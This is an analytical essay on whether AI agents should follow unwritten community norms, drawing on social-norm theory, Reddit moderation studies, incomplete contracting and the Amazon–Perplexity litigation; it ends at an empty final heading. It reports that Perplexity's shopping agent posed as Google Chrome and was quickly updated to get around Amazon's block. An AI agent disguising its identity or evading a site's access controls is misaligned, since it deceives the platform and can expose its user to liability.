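# Should AI agents follow unwritten community norms?

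## What unwritten norms are and why written rules leave room for them

An unwritten norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that nobody has set down as a rule, though breaking it draws disapproval or worse. Families, offices, sports clubs and internet forums all have them. For most of history only people had to deal with these norms, but now AI agents do too. These are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as posting, editing, buying or submitting code. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that browse the discussion boards of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to pick up solutions from other agents. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written replies in health-support forums, sometimes posted without disclosure. *NormGym* (2026) calls the norms that agents meet in such places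 "local, unwritten, and often arbitrary".

Suppose a neighbourhood tool library lends drills, saws and ladders through an online booking page. The page sets no limit on how many tools one person may book, but members take one at a time, and the regulars would think poorly of anyone who took everything. One member is building a fence this weekend and tells her AI agent to book the tools for it. Four of the listed tools would help, and the agent can book all four in under a second. The member is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and she has not said how many tools would be too many.

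### Habits, conventions and norms

A stated rule is a requirement that a community or its owner has written down where newcomers can find it, such as a line on the booking page requiring tools to be returned by Sunday evening. The one-tool limit is an unwritten norm, but not everything members regularly do is a norm. If most members collect their tools on Saturday morning, someone who comes on Tuesday may surprise the volunteer at the desk but annoys nobody. Saturday collection is only a habit, so an agent that books a Tuesday slot does nothing wrong.

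A convention is a regular way of doing things that people follow because others do. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) gives the examples of placing the fork to the left of the plate and of greeting strangers by bowing, shaking hands or pressing the palms together. It hardly matters which greeting a population settles on, so long as it settles on one. A visitor who bows where everyone shakes hands causes a moment's confusion and looks a little odd. The visitor mostly bears the loss, so others have little reason to punish the mistake.

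The members of her imaginary motorcycle club all wear a red bandanna. This is a norm rather than just a custom of dress, because they would take offence at a member who came without one, and would say so. The difference lies in what the members think of each other's conduct, which an outsider cannot tell from their clothes.

Bicchieri defines social norms using two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough of the group conforms. A normative expectation is a belief that enough of the group thinks one should conform, and may punish those who don't. On her account, people follow a convention because of empirical expectations alone, but they prefer to follow a social norm only if they hold both kinds of expectation. Moral norms differ from both because people's allegiance to them does not depend on what others do. For example, the fact that nobody else pays is a tolerable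 excuse for not paying one's dues, but other people's participation in an atrocity does not excuse joining in.

If every past loan in the tool library's booking log were for a single tool, the log would support the empirical expectation that members borrow one tool at a time. It would not establish the normative expectation, because members may never have needed two tools at once. Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, so they can be mistaken, and they can differ from what a person privately thinks is right. When the two conflict, Bicchieri predicts that people will act on what they believe the group thinks. A group can therefore maintain a norm that most of its members dislike.

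She also uses game theory to show why norms need enforcing when conventions mostly do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. With no norm in place, each person's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get their third choice. A norm of cooperation changes the ranking because the group now punishes defectors. Mutual cooperation becomes the first choice, mutual defection the second, and defecting against a cooperator the third. The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate, but mutual defection also remains stable because nobody wants to be the only cooperator. The tool library plausibly poses the same dilemma, since each borrower would like to take whatever they want, but all of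 them are worse off if everyone does.

A sanction is any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, from silence or criticism to exclusion. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also count expressions of approval as sanctions. Many sanctions are mild. A contributor to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, describes a forum whose members do not answer one troll who has been there for years. Nobody reproaches newcomers who answer him, but long-standing members apologise if they do, and one who keeps answering may get a barbed joke. Sanctions at work can be much more severe. Bicchieri points out that reputation, gossip and blacklisting often govern relations between employers and employees more than the contract does.

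Conventions and norms can be hard to tell apart. Bicchieri considers two people who rely on a shared signalling code and agree on a fine for carelessness, and asks whether their convention has become a norm. Her answer depends on why they keep to the code. If they mainly want to be understood, it remains a convention despite the fine. Leibo and colleagues instead call a behaviour normative when a widespread conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. The two accounts would classify some borderline cases differently, but under both, the one-tool limit is a norm if members would hold a breach against the borrower, and otherwise just something members happen to do.

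### Why the rules run out

The library could easily write its limit down in five words, and communities do write many rules. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits, the user-run forums on Reddit, for the years 2018 to 2023. But someone has to word each rule, the others have to agree to it, and every newcomer has one more line to read. A library whose members already take one tool at a time has no reason to go to the trouble.

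Communities usually write a rule after somebody does something nobody had thought of. Leibmann and colleagues note that communities change their rules as they grow and in response to events, and in their data a set of rules stood unchanged for 378 days on average. Members and moderators had to settle whatever came up in the meantime without new text. An expectation may also be unwritten because nobody has breached it yet. The tool library's page was designed for people, who have to think about how much they can carry home and whom they will meet at the desk. Its designer would not have been thinking of software that can claim every tool in the catalogue in a second.

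Even when a written rule exists, people have to interpret it. MeatballWiki gives the example of a forum that bans profanity. Whether the sentence "My damned computer locked up yesterday" breaks that rule depends on what the members consider profanity. Adding a definition wouldn't solve the problem, because members would then have to interpret the words of the definition.

Some expectations cannot be written down. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how far to stand from a conversation partner. People readily agree on when someone is too close, yet they could not state a common standard. Leibo and colleagues reserve the term "implicit norm" for cases like this, which makes it narrower than "unwritten norm". The distinction matters in practice because a community that worries about agents can publish a norm that is merely unwritten, but may have nothing to publish except examples if its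 members know the norm only tacitly.

### What Reddit moderators remove

The largest body of evidence on how much communities enforce beyond their written rules comes from Reddit. Each subreddit has moderators, usually regulars of the forum, who can delete comments. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) tried to infer the norms from these deletions. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved public comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded replies to removed comments, which often disappear only because the parent did, and kept only the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals. This left 2,831,664 removed comments.

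They then trained a separate text classifier for each subreddit, on equal numbers of its removed and surviving comments, to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict which subreddits would have removed it, then grouped the subreddits by these predictions into ten clusters. Three annotators read samples of the comments on which each cluster's classifiers agreed and named the norm that the comments seemed to break.

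The result was norms at three levels. Eight were "macro" norms, drawn from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. These included personal attacks, racist and homophobic slurs, and criticism of moderators. Another 21 were "meso" norms, which only some clusters of subreddits enforced. Several clusters, for instance, removed comments that only said thank you, apparently as clutter. The remaining 15 were "micro" norms, specific to single subreddits. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it.

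Chandrasekharan and colleagues write that far more of these norms lack a matching written rule than have one, but they give no count, so the size of the gap remains their impression. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody recorded why moderators removed each comment, and the annotators could not say what norm was at stake in 32 of the 100 topics. Some of the norms they did name look doubtful. "Talking about guns" and "excessive hedging" appear as norm violations in a cluster of 43 subreddits that includes forums for basketball and cute animals, but they read more like things that removed comments happened to contain than offences members would recognise. The evidence also falls short of Bicchieri's definition, because removals show what moderators punish but not whether members think the punishment is deserved.

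A comment that stays up has not necessarily met with approval. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed only one in twenty norm-breaking comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) later examined this gap by testing how well language models could predict the same removals across 97 subreddits. It used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards a model both for catching removals and for avoiding false alarms. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the model trained on past removals scored 0.82.

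The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was asked whether the rules prohibited a comment when it had them, but whether moderators would delete the comment when it did not. Kim and colleagues also do not date the rules, which may be years newer than the removals. They offer two explanations for the overall result, and both seem right. Most violations, about 70 per cent by an earlier estimate, are insults, hate speech or spam, which a model can already recognise as unwelcome. For more local rules, the wording often does not show which criteria moderators apply. A good part of what communities leave unwritten is therefore common decency that any newcomer could guess, and the difficulty for an agent lies in the rest.

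Members' votes also provide evidence of unwritten norms. Mittal and colleagues studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use, which had 42 written rules between them. The rules relevant to written replies covered six subjects, including anonymity, stigma and self-promotion. The researchers then compared the most upvoted comments with the most downvoted ones and searched earlier research on such forums. They found expectations outside these six subjects, such as that a reply should reassure people and should not overwhelm someone in distress with information. Because votes come from members rather than moderators, they are closer to what Bicchieri means by a norm, though the sample was only 50 posts. Together with the deletions, they make it unlikely that an agent could learn what a forum expects just by reading its rules.

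### Who the "should" is for

People usually think about an agent's conduct in terms of two parties, a principal who wants something and an agent that must be made to do it. Leibo and colleagues criticise this picture as solipsistic because it leaves out everyone else who has to live with the result. In the tool library, those people are the other members. They gave the agent no instructions and may not know it exists, but its actions affect whether they find tools on the shelf on Saturday.

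Whether agents should follow unwritten norms is first a question about what people should do. Developers have to decide what dispositions to build into an agent, and deployers, the businesses and individuals who put one to work, have to decide what to permit it to do. The question may also concern the agents themselves, if they can have duties. Philosophers have not settled whether they can, but most of the argument does not depend on it. A developer can be at fault for building an agent that empties tool libraries, whether or not the agent is also at fault.

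There are three main answers. The first is that agents should follow local norms by default, so the fence-builder's agent would book one tool and ask her before booking more. The second is that only stated rules and the user's instructions bind an agent, so it may book all four tools, and a library that objects can post a limit on its page. The third is that an agent should follow an unwritten norm only if the norm passes a moral test. A limit that shares scarce tools fairly would probably pass, but one that served to keep newcomers away would not.

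## The case for following local norms by default

People who give each other instructions leave much of what they want unsaid and rely on shared norms to supply the rest. The fence-builder did not tell her agent to leave some tools for other members, but she would not have told a neighbour running the same errand either. This is the first argument for following local norms by default. The second is that norms last only while enough of the people and agents in a community uphold them.

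### What an instruction leaves out

Economists and legal scholars study this problem as incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible circumstance, and in practice nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party would expect delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the promise looks complete.

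Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything and because working out terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth. Some matters are too hard to describe precisely or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions in training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right score for every possible pair of input and output.

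The main illustration is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot earns points for moving boxes and loses none for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentioned only the boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call her duty to avoid breaking the vase an implied term, because it is part of the contract under law and custom even though neither party mentioned it.

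Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building in the missing norm is as impossible as writing the complete contract. A ban on breaking vases is wrong if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need at once. But it may be right if those people hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They argue that designers should therefore build agents that can predict what the community at hand would condemn, whatever its norms. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any robust solution will need this ability.

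Research on the economics of incentives shows that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. This is one reason to pay teachers a salary rather than a bonus for test scores. Rewarding a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing is fairly easy, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder. The same problem would arise for a booking agent whose developers scored it on the number of requests it filled.

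The contract argument doesn't explain why an agent should consider people outside the contract, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do count others affected by an agent among the people whose values matter. An implied term belongs to the deal between the principal and the agent. In the vase story, the person who hired the carrier may well own the vase, but in the tool library the loss falls on other members. If the fence-builder told her agent to take all four tools and ignore the other members, her instructions would leave no gap for an implied term to fill. That case needs a second argument, about what the norm does for everyone else.

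### How a group keeps its norms going

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model how a group can deter bad behaviour without police or courts to impose penalties. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer pays in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by skimping on delivery. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy in the next period.

Skimping on one buyer gains the seller c. If that buyer alone stays away for a period, the seller loses δ(P − c), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the seller cares about next period's profit. If both buyers stay away, the loss doubles. A lone boycott therefore fails and a joint one works whenever

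δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

Suppose the price is $100, proper delivery costs $55, and δ is 0.9. Skimping on one buyer saves the seller $55, which is more than the $40.50 lost if only that buyer leaves but less than the $81 lost if both do. Each buyer is therefore protected only if the other will punish the seller even when she wasn't the one cheated.

This requires the buyers to agree on what counts as a wrong. Each has her own view, shaped by her business, of whether a late delivery or cheaper packaging breaks the deal, and the others cannot work out what that view is. They need a shared way to classify acts as wrongful or not, with results everyone can predict. A merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court can supply one without the power to enforce it.

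The buyers also need a reason to punish, since a boycott means going without goods they want. In the model, they boycott to signal that they still find the arrangement worth supporting. If one buyer keeps buying after the seller has cheated the other, everyone concludes that she no longer does. The seller then faces no threat of a joint boycott and can skimp freely on both of them, so she boycotts now to protect herself later. Once the classification and the willingness to punish are both in place, the seller complies, and the buyers rarely have to carry out the threat.

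In the model, a norm looks like a shared asset that outsiders can damage without meaning to. But the model fits unwritten norms imperfectly. Hadfield and Weingast wanted to explain law, and they assume that an identifiable body deliberately chose the classification. They contrast this with spontaneous social order, which includes norms like the one-tool limit. The library's members can only infer the classification from what others do and complain about, and nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement. The signal is also unusually strong with two buyers, because either can end the arrangement alone. In a library with 300 members, hardly anyone would notice one person's silence.

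### Why agents would have to enforce norms too

Suppose one of the two buyers has an AI agent do her purchasing and tells it to get the best value. The seller cheats the other buyer, who stays away, but the agent goes on ordering because its own deliveries have been fine. The seller loses $40.50, keeps the $55, and has good reason to cheat again. The agent has removed the other buyer's protection without lying or breaking a promise. If many people delegated their dealings to agents like this, human sellers would also have less reason to behave well.

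In its strongest form, the view that AI agents should follow local norms by default requires normative competence as well as obedience. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, tell which behaviour drew them and adjust one's conduct. The agent has to notice both open complaints and quiet sanctions, such as a forum thread that goes silent after its post. It has to do this as it acts, because a list of norms that developers compiled during training would miss local ones and go out of date.

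Being able to predict penalties wouldn't be enough, since an agent could use that skill to break norms where nobody is looking. Guilt and shame partly protect people from this temptation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. They suggest that an AI system could have a counterpart that would count against any action the system predicts the community would judge wrongful, whether or not a penalty would follow.

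The most doubtful part of this view is that agents should also help enforce norms. Punishing others takes time and loses people goodwill, so they do it sparingly. An agent loses almost nothing by scolding or shunning someone, and thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake about who deserves it. Enforcement can also preserve norms that most members would be glad to lose. The example of the seller supports a more modest duty. The purchasing agent needed only to stop ordering, or to tell its principal what had happened and let her decide, without going looking for offenders.

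### Why pointless norms might matter

A silly rule is an enforced norm, such as a dress code, whose content makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare. An agent that could safely ignore all silly rules would have far fewer norms to learn.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that ignoring unwritten norms may do harm. Their first example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow over a grill. On nine foraging trips, they used only nine of the 402 arrows they carried and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the village. An AI system that learned to make arrows by copying only the steps that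 help them fly would make the same kind of mistake as this man.

Their model explains how such rules could be useful. Members of a group meet in random pairs, and in each meeting an outsider has the chance to break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Some members always punish violations they witness and others never do, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the outsider obeys and loses one when he does not. If the rule is silly, the victim is unaffected either way. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. They can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. Ignoring the small loss that punishers take in every meeting to signal that they are punishers, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the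 group are punishers.

In the model, silly rules add meetings without replacing any important ones. When nine rules in ten are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for each important meeting instead of one, and nothing is at stake in nine of those observations. So she finds out sooner whether she can rely on the group.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 under three conditions. In the first, 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone had good reason to believe this. Silly rules then only lost members points. With a fee of 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. This is to be expected, since an important meeting is worth 0.1 points to a member on average, while a punisher loses 0.2 points in fees over ten meetings.

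In the second condition the share of punishers was the same, but members had lost confidence in their estimate of it. They treated the estimate as if it rested on two observations rather than fifty, so seeing a single passive bystander would lower it from 60 to 40 per cent. Silly rules now held groups together when fees were low. About three quarters of the groups in which nine out of ten rules were silly survived 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down. In the third condition only 40 per cent were punishers, so members were better off leaving, and the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

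Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They placed groups of eight learning agents in a simulated field of berries. Each berry was worth four points, but eating a pink one poisoned the agent, and after 100 time steps its later berries were worth only one point. One version had no rules. In another, eating a pink berry gave the agent a mark that the other agents could see, and they could earn 15 points by zapping a marked agent. A third version kept this taboo and added the same one on a harmless berry.

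Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came too late for them to connect to the berry. They learned to avoid it with one taboo, and learned faster with a second, pointless taboo. The extra violations gave them more practice at punishing, which is the same skill whichever rule is broken, and better punishment taught everyone to leave the poison alone. In the middle of training, the groups with the pointless taboo collected clearly more reward, even after accounting for losses from punishment, but the advantage did not last.

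The two benefits apply to today's agents to different degrees. A language model has read a great deal about how people criticise each other and needs little practice at it, so the berry experiment may matter more for theories of human culture than for agents. The information benefit applies more readily. On some of the subreddits in the study of removed comments, moderators deleted comments that only said thank you. A newcomer who sees this happen learns, without anyone being harmed, that the moderators are active and will probably deal with abuse as well.

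If many agents ignored such norms, members could lose that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether a fleet of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would weaken a group in the same way as having fewer of those rules, but leave the question open. They also raise the opposite concern, that machines that enforce silly rules could make those rules more rigid and change what they mean. They advise that an AI system should be able to tell silly rules from important ones, so that when it cannot follow every rule, it compromises on the silly ones first.

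Neither study shows that enforcement is good in itself, because the researchers made the important rules beneficial from the start. Practice at punishing violations would presumably help a group enforce a harmful rule just as well.

### Appropriateness without calculation

In all these models, individuals weigh costs and benefits. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most people instead follow norms by asking themselves, in effect, what "a person such as I" would do in the circumstances. In this account, they answer by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, using everything they have absorbed from their culture.

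This theory is meant to explain five features of norms: they vary with context, their content is largely arbitrary, people mostly follow them out of habit, they can change quickly, and sanctions maintain them. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. But they object that in rational-choice models, among which they include Hadfield and Weingast's, the modeller has to supply the payoffs from outside the model, and small changes in those payoffs can reverse the result. In their own account, people acquire tastes and preferences through the same cultural learning as norms.

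An agent that calculated penalties would need another reason to leave the tools on the shelf when no one was watching, while one that acted out of habit might never consider taking them. Habit's weakness is that it depends on precedent, and members have plenty of experience of what a person does at a lending desk but little of what software should do there.

The words "a person such as I" are also hard to apply to an agent. Leibo and colleagues stress that appropriate conduct depends on role, so the same act may suit a judge but not a litigant. An agent booking for a member might be held to the standards for members, for a member's assistant, or for some new role the library has not yet considered. Following local norms by default therefore can't always mean copying what the humans do. The theory also describes how norms work, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that an agent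 ought to follow them.

### What developers ask for

Developers have begun to write some of this into their instructions for models. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a "strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior" when Claude is deciding whether to take drastic action on its own judgement or cooperate with its principals. The passage does not address what Claude owes to a forum or a library whose members are not its principals.

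OpenAI comes closer. Its *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced its first public guidelines for model behaviour, listed respect for social norms under the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI", making it largely a matter of the company's reputation. The October 2026 version puts norms under care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, according to the same article. "Those affected" would naturally include the other members of the tool library.

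OpenAI's reasoning resembles the argument from incomplete contracts. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The document is founded on faithfulness to human intent, so a default about norms presumably gives way in many cases when a user asks for something else. It is unclear how much difference the change will make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and fail to show what a model should do in hard cases. The one-tool limit is such a case, because the user's wishes conflict with the members' expectations and no serious harm is at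 stake.

### Whether an enforced norm deserves to be followed

A norm can be common and enforced without being good, because it can serve the people who enforce it at the expense of those they enforce it against. Villages have successfully enforced caste boundaries by shunning people who married outside their caste. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the buyers support the shared classification as long as it suits them well enough, but it need not suit the seller, who merely complies.

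Norms also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines which learn norms from collections of text may keep recently abandoned norms alive. Children's stories, for example, may reflect outdated ideas about parenting. Normative competence is a partial answer, since an agent that watches how members react today depends less on old texts. But if agents make up much of the membership and copy one another, the reactions they observe will partly be their own.

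Supporters can reply that the view rests on respect for a community's ability to settle its own affairs and change its mind, not on the goodness of each norm. Hadfield and Weingast include openness among the features that keep their order stable, meaning that people whose private judgements differ have some way of bringing them into the shared classification. Members who can contest a norm can also repair it. An agent that follows the norm in the meantime leaves that decision to them, which it would not do if it obeyed only the norms it approved of. One developer's model may act in thousands of communities at once, so its private standards, which nobody voted for, could override many local ones.

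This is a good reply where members can contest the norm, as on a wiki with a busy discussion page. Unwritten norms often have no such forum. There is no text to amend, and anyone who raises the matter may be told that no rule exists. People a norm excludes from the community have even less chance to object. The reply therefore supports following norms by default, but not regardless of what they require, and its support is weaker where the people a norm burdens have no say in it.

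In the tool library, following the default risks little even if the pattern turns out not to be a norm. The agent notices the one-tool pattern in the booking log but cannot tell whether it is a norm or only a habit. It books the tool that the fence-builder needs first, tells her what it noticed, and offers to ask the volunteer at the desk about the other three. If the pattern is only a habit, she loses a few minutes, or at worst a ladder that somebody else reserves in the meantime. If it is a norm, the agent has spared her the regulars' disapproval and left three tools for people who were counting on them. She may reply that she wants all four anyway. In that case the incomplete contract no longer gives the agent a reason to hold back, but the other members' interest in the norm still does. The agent should at least tell her that she may be breaking an expectation and suggest that she check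 with the desk first.

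## The case for binding agents only by stated rules and their users' instructions

On a narrower view of an agent's job, the fence-builder's agent should book all four tools, because she asked for them and nothing on the booking page forbids it. One argument for this view is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know a rule before anyone holds them to it. Another is loyalty, since an agent acts for its user and shouldn't give up her interests to satisfy strangers' unstated wishes. The two arguments often appear together, but they can conflict. If an owner publishes a rule that users dislike, the users can't complain of a lack of notice, but loyalty to a user may still be a reason for her agent to ignore the rule.

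### Fair notice

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained what notice requires in *The Morality of Law* (1964) through the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases one by one without arriving at general rules. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to things people have already done, and words them so that nobody can understand them. His rules contradict each other, demand the impossible, and change too often to follow. Finally, he publishes good rules but ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller thought that a ruler who fails completely in any one of these ways has not made law at all, and he saw no ground for a moral duty to obey a secret rule.

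The tool library's one-tool limit does badly by this standard. Nobody has published it or even put it into words, so a member can't tell whether a drill and a box of drill bits count as one tool or two. If the regulars don't complain until Saturday, the fence-builder will learn of the rule only after breaking it. The same thing happened to people on r/AskReddit when moderators removed their comments for citing Wikipedia, which no written rule prohibited. This hurts newcomers most, and AI agents are newcomers in almost every community they enter.

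Unwritten norms can also hide who is in charge. Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, made this argument in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970. Many groups in the women's liberation movement had rejected leaders and formal procedures as oppressive. Freeman argued that friendships still gave these groups a structure. The friends talked between meetings and listened to each other more than to others, so they made most of the decisions. Other members didn't know how to influence the group, and they couldn't remove leaders whom nobody had appointed. Freeman thought that loose groups worked well for sharing experiences, but that groups with tasks to carry out should make their procedures explicit and give authority to people who answer to the group.

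Suppose regulars at a tool library sometimes take two tools and nobody minds, but people disapprove when a new member does the same. A written limit would give her a rule to cite. An agent that learned the norm by watching would probably learn the favouritism too, concluding that regulars may take two tools and newcomers only one.

Someone can have fair notice of an unwritten rule, though, as long as they could have known about it. Fuller himself, in his 1969 essay *Human Interaction and the Law*, described customary law as a language of interaction, through which people learn what to expect of each other. An agent that has seen a booking log full of single-tool loans has some notice, and the fence-builder, who is a member, may have plenty.

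Lack of notice also gives the regulars a good reason to go easy on someone who didn't know about the limit. It gives someone who suspects there is a limit, and could ask about it, much less reason to go ahead.

### Loyalty to the user

If the fence-builder may do something herself, it seems she may also have software do it for her. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, uses the history of web browsers to defend this idea. Engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it works for the person using it. It can block advertisements, translate a page or read it aloud without the site's permission. An AI agent that shops for its user could likewise skip sponsored products and rank the rest by what she wants. Executives have long had personal assistants to do this sort of thing, but most people could never afford one.

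Loyalty matters because the people an agent deals with often want something different from what its user wants. A shopkeeper, for example, would be happy if customers thought it rude to compare prices. An agent that deferred to every such wish would represent its user badly, and she might never find out what it had conceded. Loyalty also makes it clearer who is responsible, since the user gave the instructions and can answer for them.

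But an agent can't inherit a permission that its user doesn't have. If the fence-builder emptied the shelf herself, the regulars would think just as poorly of her. The loyalty argument shows that her agent owes the other members no more than she does, but it doesn't show that she owes them nothing. To show that, its supporters also need the fair notice argument.

An agent could also obey its user's instructions and still serve her badly. She probably cares more about her standing among her neighbours than about saving a second trip to the library. A loyal human assistant who noticed the custom would mention it.

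Treating the agent's acts as the user's own raises another problem, because whether an act is acceptable depends partly on how much of it people can do. A library can tolerate a member who checks the booking page for a popular saw twice a day, but perhaps not fifty agents that check it every second.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known test of the loyalty argument is a dispute over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

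Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave the company's account of the dispute in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in customers' accounts, identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, as its Conditions of Use require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then set up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

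Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the user had given. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company called Power Ventures.

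The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out her order on 4 August. It reasoned that the statutes apply to a person who accesses a computer, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since it rested partly on the claim that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out.

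The ruling supports the loyalty argument because the court treated the agent's actions as the user's. But it is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges were assessing only who was likely to win, and that an agent with more autonomy, or a direct connection to the website's servers, might lead to a different result. The judges also left open contract claims, adding in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

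Amazon has since turned to those terms. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to shop saw a popup stating that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. If the user counts as the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking the contract. That should worry anyone who wants agents to be loyal, because an agent that ignores a site's terms for its user's sake may leave her to face the consequences.

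Perplexity had fair notice of Amazon's conditions because they were public, Amazon's staff had contacted the company, and its lawyer had written a four-page letter. So the principle of fair notice favours Amazon here, while loyalty to users favours Perplexity. Anyone who thinks that only stated rules and users' instructions bind an agent still has to say which comes first when they conflict.

Educated Guesswork argues that a site's terms should not decide what software its customers use. If they did, a shop could also forbid ad blockers and sue the companies that make them. This objection is strong against rules about what happens on the user's own screen, but weaker against a rule that agents must identify themselves, which takes little from the user unless the site then blocks her agent. Sites do treat browsers differently depending on how they identify themselves, which is why Vivaldi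 and Brave often present themselves as Chrome. Amazon's treatment of Muse suggests that blocking is a realistic worry.

Amazon's case against Perplexity has little bearing on unwritten norms. Amazon appealed to custom in a public statement, pointing out that food delivery apps and online travel agencies work openly with restaurants and airlines, but its legal claims don't depend on that custom. Amazon is also an owner protecting its shop, and other shoppers lose nothing obvious when Comet skips an advertisement, whereas at the tool library the other members lose. A final win for Perplexity would show that loyalty to a user can sometimes prevail over an owner's stated rule, but it wouldn't affect the members' claim to a drill on Saturday.

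### Writing norms down for machines

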